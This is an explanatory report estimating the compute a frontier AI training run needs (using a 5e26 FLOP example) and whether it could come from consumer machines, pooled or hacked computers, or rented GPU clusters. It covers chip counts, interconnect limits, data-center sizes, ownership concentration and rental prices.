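# Can a frontier AI training run be assembled from rented or hacked computers?

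## What does a frontier training run require?

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. The model starts as an enormous set of random numbers, called parameters. Computers feed it text and other data, measure how badly it predicts that data, and adjust the parameters slightly to improve its predictions. They repeat this process for months. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, do this using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips at a time.

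That concentration is convenient for regulators because a large cluster, meaning chips joined by fast connections so that they can work on one job, is expensive and hard to overlook. Several governments attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks how much computing power goes into AI. Rules built around clusters would be less effective if someone without a cluster could assemble the same computing power from other people's machines. Whether this is possible depends as much on how quickly the machines can pass results to one another as on how much arithmetic a run takes.

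### Counting the arithmetic

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The speed of a chip or cluster is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

For most language models, two quantities are enough for a decent estimate of training compute. One is N, the number of parameters. The other is D, the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model processes in training. Then

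C = 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP. The 6 has a simple origin. When the model makes a prediction, in what engineers call the forward pass, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, another 4. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the manual for the institute's database of models, uses this rule with one adjustment: some models send each token through only a part of their parameters, and for those N covers only the active part.

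Today's language models descend from the original Transformer of 2017, which is small enough to work through as an example. It had 213 million parameters, and its developers trained it for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, so D was 7.5 billion. The rule gives 6 × 213 million × 7.5 billion, or about 9.6e18 FLOP ("e18" means "times 10^18", so this is 9.6 billion billion operations). Epoch AI counted the operations layer by layer and got 7e18. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters in lookup tables for words, which need no multiplication. Without them, the rule gives 6.8e18.

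### From arithmetic to chips

Because clusters contain many kinds of chip, analysts usually measure their capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match it. The H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 1e15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and about 2e15 on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but quicker to process, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* compares chips by their maximum speed at 8-bit precision, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 at that precision counts as two.

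No training run reaches its chips' theoretical maximum speed, because chips lose time waiting for data from memory and for results from other chips. The share of that speed a run achieves is its utilization, and Epoch AI puts the typical range for large runs at 30 to 50%. At 35% utilization, a single H100 could train the 2017 Transformer in under six hours.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, allows a check at a much larger scale because Meta published more about it than most developers do about their models. Epoch AI estimates that training the 405-billion-parameter model took 3.8e25 FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens by the 6ND rule. Meta used around 16,000 H100s for 72 days. At full speed, those chips would have performed 1e26 FLOP, so the estimate implies a plausible utilization of about 38%.

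### What happens in one training step

In each training step, the chips divide up a batch of data, which is a few million tokens for a large model. They run the data forward through the model, compare its predictions with the tokens that actually came next, and work backwards to compute a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the error. Different groups of chips process different data and so compute different gradients. They exchange and average these gradients, and then all the groups apply the same update to the parameters. In the standard method, the next batch can't begin until this update is finished, because its predictions need the updated parameters.

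Chip speed determines how long the arithmetic takes, but memory can also limit a training run in two ways. The first is capacity. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, Llama's 405 billion parameters fill 810 gigabytes. *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, a data sheet from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 80 gigabytes of memory per chip. Eleven H100s could hold the parameters, but not also the gradients, the intermediate results and the running statistics needed for the update, so a single working copy of the model has to be spread over many chips.

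Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move numbers between its memory and its arithmetic units, is the other problem. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that multiplying two square tables with d rows each takes about 2d³ operations but only about 3d² reads and writes, so smaller tables need more data movement per operation. An H100 moves 3.35 terabytes a second, so with 16-bit numbers, its arithmetic units sit idle part of the time if the tables have fewer than roughly 900 rows. Splitting a model across more chips makes each chip's tables smaller, and once they fall below that size, extra chips add little.

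Connections between chips matter most for the question of scattered machines, and how much they matter depends on how engineers divide the work. Epoch AI describes four methods, which large runs combine:

| Method | How it divides the work | When chips must exchange results |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Each group of chips processes different data | Once per step, before the update |
| Pipeline parallelism | Each chip holds some of the model's layers | Whenever data passes from one group of layers to the next |
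| Tensor parallelism | Each chip holds a slice of every layer | After every one or two multiplications |
| Expert parallelism | Each chip holds some of a model's specialized sub-networks | Twice in every layer block, to send tokens out and to merge the results |

Falcon-180B's training run used 4,096 chips, combining 64-way data parallelism, 8-way pipeline parallelism and 8-way tensor parallelism (64 × 8 × 8). Engineers use tensor parallelism only between chips with the fastest links, such as those inside an eight-chip H100 server, where each chip has a link of 450 gigabytes a second.

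A rough calculation shows that the ordinary training method is impractical without such links and so belongs in a data center. With a batch of four million tokens, the size used for GPT-3 and Falcon-180B, training a model of Llama's size on 15.6 trillion tokens takes 3.9 million steps. A 72-day schedule leaves 1.6 seconds for each step. The gradient, at two bytes per parameter, is again 810 gigabytes, which a connection of 100 megabits per second needs about 18 hours to send once. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but past a certain size the model also learns less from each token. Low-communication training, in which machines work alone for long stretches and exchange small, compressed updates, greatly reduces the time spent on communication.

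Network delay slows training even when bandwidth is high. With tensor parallelism, a model of 120 layers needs about 480 exchanges in each step, one after another. At 9 microseconds each, the figure Epoch AI uses for links within a cluster, they take 4 milliseconds in total. At 50 milliseconds each, as might happen between distant cities, they would take 24 seconds, not counting computation.

Within a well-connected cluster, data movement doesn't prevent training runs at present scales. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it would start to sharply reduce efficiency at around 2e28 FLOP for a three-month run, about 40 times the largest published compute estimate for any model. Epoch assumed the hardware and batch sizes of the time, and larger batches would raise the limit.

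### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

Everything so far describes pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data. Chips communicate most in this phase because they must combine a full gradient at every step.

Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an update makes the better ones more likely. The updates still require computers to exchange gradients. But much of the computing goes into writing the attempts, which separate copies of the model can do independently. The copies send back text and scores, which are small, and receive new parameters from time to time. So reinforcement learning should tolerate slow connections better than pretraining does, although this is inferred from how the work is divided, not measured directly.

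Reinforcement learning also uses the chips less efficiently than pretraining, because the model writes one token at a time, and each token requires reading many parameters from memory but doing little arithmetic. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a utilization of 15 to 35% for pretraining and 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, though the second figure is uncertain because their appendix uses 1 to 10%. Their pretraining range is lower than usual because the Chinese companies they studied used the H800, which matches the H100 in peak speed but has slower memory and links.

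Pretraining is the hard case for anyone with scattered hardware. Inference, which means running a finished model for its users, doesn't need one huge cluster, because it involves no gradients and each copy of the model answers its own requests. Thousands of copies can run in different places. Each copy of a large model still needs several chips with good links between them, and memory matters so much that Epoch AI introduced an index in November 2026 that adds memory and chip-to-chip communication to FLOP/s, according to its overview page *AI chips*.

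### A run of 5e26 FLOP

The largest training run with a published estimate is that of xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, which used about 5e26 FLOP. *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a public forecasting question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, cited this Epoch AI estimate in September 2025. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run a year later.

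An H100 at 1e15 FLOP/s and 35% utilization performs 3.5e14 useful operations a second. Dividing 5e26 by that gives 1.4e12 chip-seconds, or roughly 45,000 chip-years: one H100 would need 45,000 years. To finish in 100 days takes about 165,000 of them. The answer moves with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Chip-years | H100s for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30% utilization | 53,000 | 193,000 |
| 35% utilization | 45,000 | 165,000 |
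| 50% utilization | 32,000 | 116,000 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of the chip time for Grok 4 | 28,000 | 103,000 |

The last row comes from a separate Epoch AI estimate that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours to train. If training used 5e26 FLOP, that implies 56% utilization at 16-bit precision, which is above the normal range. xAI may have done some of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic, or one of the estimates may be off. Both estimates rest largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI calls vague. The safest reading is that the example requires between 100,000 and 200,000 H100s for 100 days, with 165,000 as a working figure.

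Extending the run to six months would reduce the number of chips needed to about 90,000, but Epoch AI observes that runs rarely last longer than that, because hardware and methods improve so fast that the finished model would be out of date. Epoch AI allows 1,700 watts per H100 for the chip, its supporting equipment and cooling. At that rate, 165,000 H100s would need about 280 megawatts of capacity, ten times what training Llama 3.1 405B required.

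The frontier has very probably moved past 5e26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the largest known data center, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, could complete the example run in about eleven days. Another year of growth at that pace would bring the largest run to 2.5e27 FLOP, which would take more than 800,000 H100s running for 100 days. No published estimate confirms a run of that size. Developers of closed models often disclose too little for anyone to calculate their training compute, so there may be no public figure for the largest models of 2026. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, wrote in a stock-market filing that Grok 5 was in training at its Colossus II site, but the passage that Willison (2026) quotes gives no compute figure. 5e26 FLOP is therefore best treated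 as a lower bound for a frontier run in late 2026.

It also covers only the final run. Developers use far more computing power on experiments, on generating data and on models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024 and, over slightly later periods, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax. Someone who already knew a working recipe could skip much of this other work, but having to find one would raise the total budget to several times that of the final run. Experiments are smaller jobs, though, and easier to spread across separate machines.

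A party that owns no cluster could try to meet these requirements in three ways. It could rent chips from a GPU cloud, a company that rents them out by the hour or under longer contracts. The fast connections can come with the chips, so the obstacles are money, supply and whatever the provider asks its customers. It could also pool many small machines over the internet with their owners' agreement, which avoids the need for one big supplier but leaves the machines connected by slow links. Or it could break into other people's computers, most of which would have the same slow links, and any owner might notice and cut off access.

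## How far apart are consumer machines and the largest AI supercomputers?

A good gaming graphics card has about a sixth of the speed of one H100, and the largest AI data center has the speed of about 1.5 million H100s. Counting only speed, nearly nine million of those cards would be needed to match the data center. The example run of 5e26 FLOP needs 165,000 H100s for 100 days, which puts it near the top of this range, far above almost every computer that individuals own, which are near the bottom.

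### From a phone to the largest site

Phones and laptops are the smallest machines worth counting. Microsoft requires laptops with its "Copilot+" label to have an AI processor capable of at least 40 trillion operations a second, and Apple gives a figure of 35 trillion for several recent iPhones. An H100 performs about 50 times as many at 8-bit precision. The laptop and phone figures overstate what these devices could contribute to a training run, because their processors are designed for inference, and a phone working at full speed soon heats up and slows down.

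The gaming card in the comparison is Nvidia's RTX 4090, which came out in 2022 at $1,600 and draws up to 450 watts. The next step up is the eight-chip server, the basic unit of most H100 clusters, which draws about 10 kilowatts. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimated that the hardware of xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, cost $7 billion for 200,000 chips. At that price of $35,000 per chip, an eight-chip server would cost roughly $280,000. A well-funded university might own a few hundred chips. Princeton, for example, bought 300 H100s for its AI researchers.

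The figures for the largest sites come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database that covered 99 sites in late November 2026. The largest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a site in Inner Mongolia, China, provides an intermediate point of comparison.

| Machine or site | H100-equivalents | Power | Cost | Time to perform 5e26 FLOP |
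|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent phone or laptop | 0.02 | 5 to 50 W | About $1,000 | 2 million years |
| RTX 4090 gaming card | 0.17 | 450 W | $1,600 | 270,000 years |
| Server with eight H100s | 8 | 10 kW | $280,000 | 5,700 years |
| University cluster | 300 | 0.4 MW | $10 million | 150 years |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 170 MW | $6.4 billion | 200 days |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | $47 billion | 11 days |

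Costs in the last two rows include land and buildings, while the other rows cover hardware only. Power in the last two rows is IT power, the electricity that the computing hardware can draw. Cooling and other overheads add another 20 to 50%. The last column assumes 35% utilization and ignores every limit except arithmetic speed. It also assumes that one run could use every chip at a site, which the owner may not allow. For example, SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the software company Cursor.

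The biggest jump in the table is from the university cluster to Horinger, a factor of 270. Even Horinger, a $6.4 billion site, has only half the chips needed to finish the example run in 100 days.

The ranking of the largest AI data centers can change within weeks. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana first with 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946. By the end of the month, Colossus 2 had passed it in power capacity. Colossus 2 already had more computing capacity because its Nvidia chips do more arithmetic per watt. It needs about 845 watts per H100-equivalent, while New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, needs about 1,270.

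### How Epoch AI estimates the size of a site

Few owners publish full details of their sites, so Epoch AI estimates much of the information from evidence such as satellite images. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors or on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a statistical model that predicts a cooling unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. Analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, at one building on Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska. The model's estimate of 210.5 megawatts of cooling almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document. Cooling capacity is slightly higher than IT power because lighting and power supplies also give off heat, so the analysts divide it by a correction factor to estimate IT power.

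Epoch AI then uses the site's power to estimate how many chips it has. If the owner hasn't disclosed which chips it installed, Epoch AI assumes the types the company was buying about three months earlier. It converts the chips' combined 8-bit speed into H100-equivalents.

Colossus 2 is a useful example because SpaceX disclosed more about it than most owners do. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the company wrote in a stock-market filing that the first cluster there had about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the servers' power and adds 14% for other IT equipment, for a total of 239 megawatts. Each processor has about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so the cluster is equivalent to about 278,000 H100s. At Epoch AI's standard rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networking,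 it cost about $9.1 billion. Satellite images from September 2025 are roughly consistent with these power figures, showing 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts.

Analysts have less evidence for most sites. Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. When analysts applied their model for evaporative cooling towers to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. They later learned that the site used a different kind of cooling. The type of chip can be just as important. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of revisions, records that in November 2026 the estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while its estimated power hardly changed, because analysts had changed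 their view of which chips it contained.

The database is also incomplete. Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46% of the world's working AI chips in early December 2026, with a range of 30 to 79%. The missing sites are mostly small, since large ones are hard to miss, although a large site outside the United States could have escaped notice. These uncertainties are small enough for a comparison with gaming cards. An error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction would put Colossus 2 at the equivalent of between six and twelve million cards.

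### A million gaming cards

To perform 5e26 FLOP in 100 days, a group of machines must complete 5.8e19 useful operations every second. Nvidia rates the RTX 4090 at 165 trillion 16-bit operations a second when the card keeps its running totals at 32-bit precision, which is normal in training because rounding errors would otherwise build up. At 35% utilization, each card would complete 58 trillion useful operations a second, so the run would need one million cards.

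The RTX 4090 runs twice as fast if it keeps its totals at 16 bits, so 500,000 cards would be enough if the model could tolerate the lost accuracy. Nvidia's RTX 5090, released in 2025, performs about 210 trillion operations a second at the higher precision, so 790,000 would be enough.

All these figures hold only if the cards never stop or wait for one another. Gaming computers spend much of the day switched off or running games. If each card worked on the run for eight hours a day, the run would need three million cards instead of one million. Waiting is also a much bigger problem for home computers than for a cluster.

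### The gap differs for speed, memory, connections and electricity

A gaming card can do a sixth of the arithmetic of an H100 at a twentieth of the price. Matching one H100 takes about $9,600 of gaming cards, not counting the rest of the computer, compared with the $35,000 per chip that xAI paid. Companies pay the higher price mostly for memory and connections, which training needs as well as arithmetic.

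| | RTX 4090 in a home | H100 in a cluster | H100's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 165 trillion FLOP/s | 989 trillion FLOP/s | 6 times |
| Memory | 24 GB | 80 GB | 3.3 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 3.3 times |
| Fastest outgoing link | 2.5 MB/s | 450 GB/s | 180,000 times |

Memory is a constraint because each consumer card holds so little. A million RTX 4090s would have 24 million gigabytes in total, almost twice as much as 165,000 H100s. But the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, which fit on 11 H100s, would fill 34 RTX 4090s, and training a copy of the model takes several times more memory than storing its parameters. So dozens of homes, and probably more than a hundred, would have to cooperate on every copy, passing intermediate results to one another within each training step. The gap per card is growing with newer data-center chips such as Nvidia's B300,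 which is used at Colossus 2 and has up to 288 gigabytes.

The gaming card's lower memory bandwidth is less of a handicap than it looks, because the card does less arithmetic per second and so needs less data. Its bandwidth is higher than an H100's in proportion to its arithmetic speed, so it can keep its arithmetic units busy with tables of about 500 rows, while an H100 needs about 900.

Home machines fall far behind in their connection to the outside world. Since 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission has defined broadband as having an upload speed of at least 20 megabits (2.5 megabytes) a second. By comparison, an H100 can typically send about 50 gigabytes a second even to chips in other servers. Even a home fiber connection of one gigabit a second would be 3,600 times slower than the link inside a server. At 20 megabits a second, a home could upload Llama's gradient only 27 times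 in the 100 days, compared with 3.9 million exchanges in ordinary training. No plausible number of extra cards would make up for this, because each brings its own slow connection, so only low-communication training could help.

Electricity is a smaller obstacle for scattered machines than for a single site, even though gaming cards are less efficient. A million RTX 4090s would draw 450 megawatts, not counting the computers around them, compared with about 280 megawatts for 165,000 H100s with all their supporting equipment and cooling. The gaming cards would draw their power through a million existing household connections, so no power company would have to supply all 450 megawatts in one place. A company building a cluster may wait years for a grid connection of that size. Each card would use 1,080 kilowatt-hours over the 100 days, which costs about $180 at typical US household prices.

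### Who owns the world's AI chips

The largest site is small compared with the world's stock of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates in *AI Chip Sales* that chipmakers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That total covers dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but not gaming cards. Most of the underlying estimates could be off by about a factor of 1.5 either way, because chipmakers don't consistently report how many chips they sell.

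Some chips were not yet running by then because installation takes time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the working stock at about 16 million H100-equivalents if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. The largest site at that time, New Carlisle, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of the higher figure. It was as fast as 2.8 million RTX 4090s. Colossus 2 has three times the capacity that New Carlisle had a year ago, but its share of the world's chips is probably no larger because the stock has kept growing. If the stock doubled or tripled in 2026, as Epoch AI expected in May, Colossus 2 has between 2% and 4% of it.

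The example run's 165,000 H100s come to about 1% of the chips that were working at the end of 2025. An outsider would have difficulty getting them because so few owners control them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, mostly in TPUs, the chips it designs for AI work.

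The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). By its central estimates, OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, and the five leading developers together were using about 6.1 million, well under half of the working stock. The rest ran video and advertisement recommendation systems, smaller companies' models, and other workloads.

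The 29% outside the five big owners amounts to almost 6 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 35 runs like the example at once. This remainder includes SpaceXAI's sites, specialized cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and most of the chips in China, so it isn't a pool of spare machines. A private person with an eight-chip server, already an extravagant purchase, owns about one part in 2.5 million of the chips sold by the end of 2025.

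### Is the gap widening?

The gap is widening quickly for a private person. The record for computing capacity at a single site has grown 3.3 times a year since August 2024, doubling about every seven months. Epoch AI fitted this trend to only ten record-holders. When it varied their sizes and dates at random to allow for errors, most of the results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. The trend has held up since then. A line fitted to data through May and extended to late November 2026 gives about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, very close to the latest estimate for Colossus 2.

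| Date | Largest site by computing capacity | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | Observed |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | Observed |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | Observed |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | Observed |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | Observed |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | Observed |
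| Early 2027 | Colossus 2 | 1,824,000 | Projected |
| January 2028 | Meta Hyperion | 3,700,000 | Projected |

"Observed" figures here are estimates of equipment already in place. The projections are less reliable. In October 2026, Epoch AI cut its projection for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.25 million. It also said in June that no site was likely to be much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027, so the record may rise more slowly for a while.

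Gaming cards have improved far more slowly. The RTX 5090 is only 27% faster than the RTX 4090, which came out more than two years earlier. In September 2024, the largest site had the speed of 600,000 RTX 4090s, then the fastest gaming card. By November 2026, the largest site had the speed of 7 million RTX 5090s, so the gap had grown almost twelvefold in 26 months. Most of this growth came from companies putting more chips in one place, which a private buyer can't copy.

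Universities and governments have also fallen behind companies, though less sharply. In a dataset by Pilz and colleagues, the speed of the leading company systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year between 2019 and 2025, and that of the leading public systems by a factor of 1.9. The gap between them therefore grew about eightfold over the six years. Companies' share of the dataset's total computing power rose from 40% to 80%. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, but Pilz and colleagues think its overall distribution is broadly representative.

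Electricity may eventually slow the growth of the largest sites. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, according to a September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for computing capacity has grown faster because newer chips do more with each watt. Pilz and colleagues calculated that if the trends up to 2025 continued, the leading system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They expected power to become the main constraint and thought companies might respond by spreading a single run over several sites.

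However, a fixed amount of training compute, such as the amount needed to match a 2025 frontier model, gets easier to assemble every year. The RTX 5090 alone cut the number of gaming cards needed for the example run by a fifth, and the next generation should reduce it again. Keeping up with the frontier would not get easier, because if training compute grows fivefold a year, the run after the example would take almost 4 million RTX 5090s.

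## Can a frontier training run be rented?

Two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, already rent data centers. Several of the world's largest AI data centers serve one of the two but belong to other companies. Epoch AI's site data for spring 2026 include the following five, each with more than the 165,000 H100-equivalents that the example run of 5e26 FLOP needs for 100 days.

| Site | Owner | Users | H100-equivalents |
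|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 690,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 510,000 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 450,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 370,000 |
| Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | Anthropic | 280,000 |

Some of these arrangements are partnerships that began before the site existed, so they are weak evidence of what a newcomer could rent. Colossus 1 is a better test, because SpaceX built it for its own use and only later looked for a tenant. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, and that either company could leave with 90 days' notice. Anthropic got all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and part of Colossus 2. SpaceX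 had capacity to rent out because it was moving its own training to Colossus 2, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, described the deal as a 180-day lease with a 90-day notice period (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic and SpaceX*, 2026). At 35% utilization, Colossus 1 could perform about 1.5e27 FLOP in 180 days, three times as much as the example run requires. Anthropic planned to use the chips mostly for inference, but SpaceX had been training models on them, so the site was suitable for either. The later version of the deal is less flexible. According to Anthropic's October stock-market filing, the earliest dates for notice under its two agreements are in January and March 2027, and the fee is about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity.

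So a frontier-sized cluster can be rented for less than a year. But Anthropic is an unusual tenant, and most of the rental market is on a much smaller scale.

### Four ways to rent

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) divides the market by contract length into long-term deals of four or five years, contracts of three months to about three years, and short-term rental. Short-term rental can be divided further into GPU clouds that rent out their own servers and marketplaces where many owners offer individual machines.

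| Type of rental | Size on offer | Commitment | Connections between machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sites, or large parts of them | 24,000 to more than 200,000 chips | Usually 4 to 5 years | Fast throughout, and the tenant can help design them |
| Reserved clusters | Dozens to thousands of chips, with one cluster of 50,000 on offer for 2027 | 3 months to 3 years | Typically about 50 GB/s per chip between servers |
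| Hourly rental | One server, sometimes several | None | 450 GB/s per chip inside a server, often much less between servers |
| Marketplaces | One machine | None | Ordinary internet connections |

A typical long-term deal covers 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Each does roughly 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100, so the chips from a single 100-megawatt contract could finish the example run in about 140 days. AI developers like these deals because they secure many chips at once and can choose the network and storage. GPU clouds like them because a signed contract with a creditworthy customer lets them borrow the money to build the cluster. Sometimes Microsoft or another of the largest cloud companies signs the contract and then rents the chips to the developer, which reassures lenders further.

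Reserved clusters suit smaller AI companies. Buyers and sellers negotiate these contracts privately, and most large GPU clouds want at least a year. During the shortage of early 2026, smaller developers began accepting terms of more than four years and paying over 20% in advance. Amazon sells shorter reservations, called Capacity Blocks, which customers pay for in full beforehand. When Amazon launched the service in 2023, it limited each order to 64 servers, or 512 chips.

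Hourly rental needs no negotiation, but chips may be unavailable. GPU clouds usually set a fixed hourly price and change it only occasionally, so in a shortage the chips run out before the price rises. SemiAnalysis reported in spring 2026 that hourly capacity was sold out for every type of chip. When its staff looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers they asked had none, and some of the biggest GPU clouds had stopped renting out single servers.

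Marketplaces are the cheapest option. On Vast.ai, an H100 cost about $1.93 an hour in June 2026, or $0.95 if the renter let the owner interrupt the job, according to *NVIDIA H100 SXM rental price per hour* (2026). But two machines on a marketplace may be in different countries, so renting a thousand of them doesn't produce a cluster. Connections also vary within a single machine. Nvidia sells a PCIe version of the H100, which fits ordinary server slots, and an SXM version, which has faster links and is used in large clusters. *how much does it cost to rent nvidia h100 gpus*, a page by GMI Cloud, which rents out both, says that PCIe clusters slow down badly beyond two to four chips when the work needs a lot of communication.

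### What the chip time costs

The cost of a rented run depends on its training compute and the hourly price of the hardware. At 35% utilization, an H100 performs 1.26e18 useful operations an hour. Renting one cost $2.95 an hour in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Amazon's prepaid Capacity Blocks cost $5.97 per H100-hour, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026).

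| Training compute | H100-hours | H100s for 100 days | Cost at $2.95 | Cost at $5.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e24 FLOP | 0.8 million | 330 | $2.3 million | $4.7 million |
| 1e25 FLOP | 8 million | 3,300 | $23 million | $47 million |
| 1e26 FLOP | 80 million | 33,000 | $230 million | $470 million |
| 5e26 FLOP | 400 million | 165,000 | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion |

For comparison, Meta reported using about 31 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. That many would now cost about $91 million at the lower price. Many companies could afford that, although Llama was close to the frontier only two years ago.

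Hourly prices are a rough guide at best. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), published by the GPU marketplace Akash, gives a range of about $2 to $12 an hour for H100s without a long contract. Advertised prices also tend to be higher than what customers pay. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-October the median advertised price was $3.53, while an index of transactions was at $2.74. Comparing offers is hard enough that S&P Global Energy, best known for pricing oil and gas, decided to publish daily prices for four Nvidia chips.

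Newer chips don't make the run cheaper at current prices. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has more and faster memory, and it cost $6.88 an hour in late November. The B200, at $9.52 an hour, does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic as the H100. That works out to around $4.20 for the equivalent of one H100-hour, or about $1.7 billion for the example run. A buyer might still prefer B200s, because the run would need fewer than half as many chips and so fewer connections between them.

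The $2.95 price also comes from a market in which most customers want far fewer than 165,000 chips. An order that large may raise the price per chip instead of earning the usual bulk discount. Musk said in late November that rents were rising for large, tightly connected clusters and falling for groups of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk sells large clusters, so he benefits if customers believe this. But a higher price for well-connected chips makes sense, because pretraining, unlike inference and other divisible work, can't easily use small groups of chips.

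Two SpaceX offers show roughly what large clusters cost to rent. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* reports the first, a cluster of about 50,000 H200s available from early 2027 at around $5 per chip-hour. On that cluster, a run of 1e26 FLOP would take 66 days and cost $400 million. The example run would take eleven months, longer than developers normally allow, and cost $2 billion.

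The second is a contract with Google. The fee is $920 million a month for approximately 110,000 Nvidia chips, or about $11.50 per chip-hour, according to a SpaceX filing that SmokingJoe (2026) reproduces on an internet forum in *SpaceX has just announced that they have entered into a $920 million*. The filing doesn't specify the type of chip, but the price is close to what SpaceX charges for its Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. If each chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, Google's cluster could complete the example run in 60 days, for two monthly payments totaling $1.8 billion.

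### Costs that the hourly price leaves out

But Google couldn't stop after two payments. Full payments began in October 2026, and according to the filing, either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice only after December 31. On the plainest reading, the shortest commitment is six months at the full rate, or $5.5 billion, which is three times the value of the chip time the run would use.

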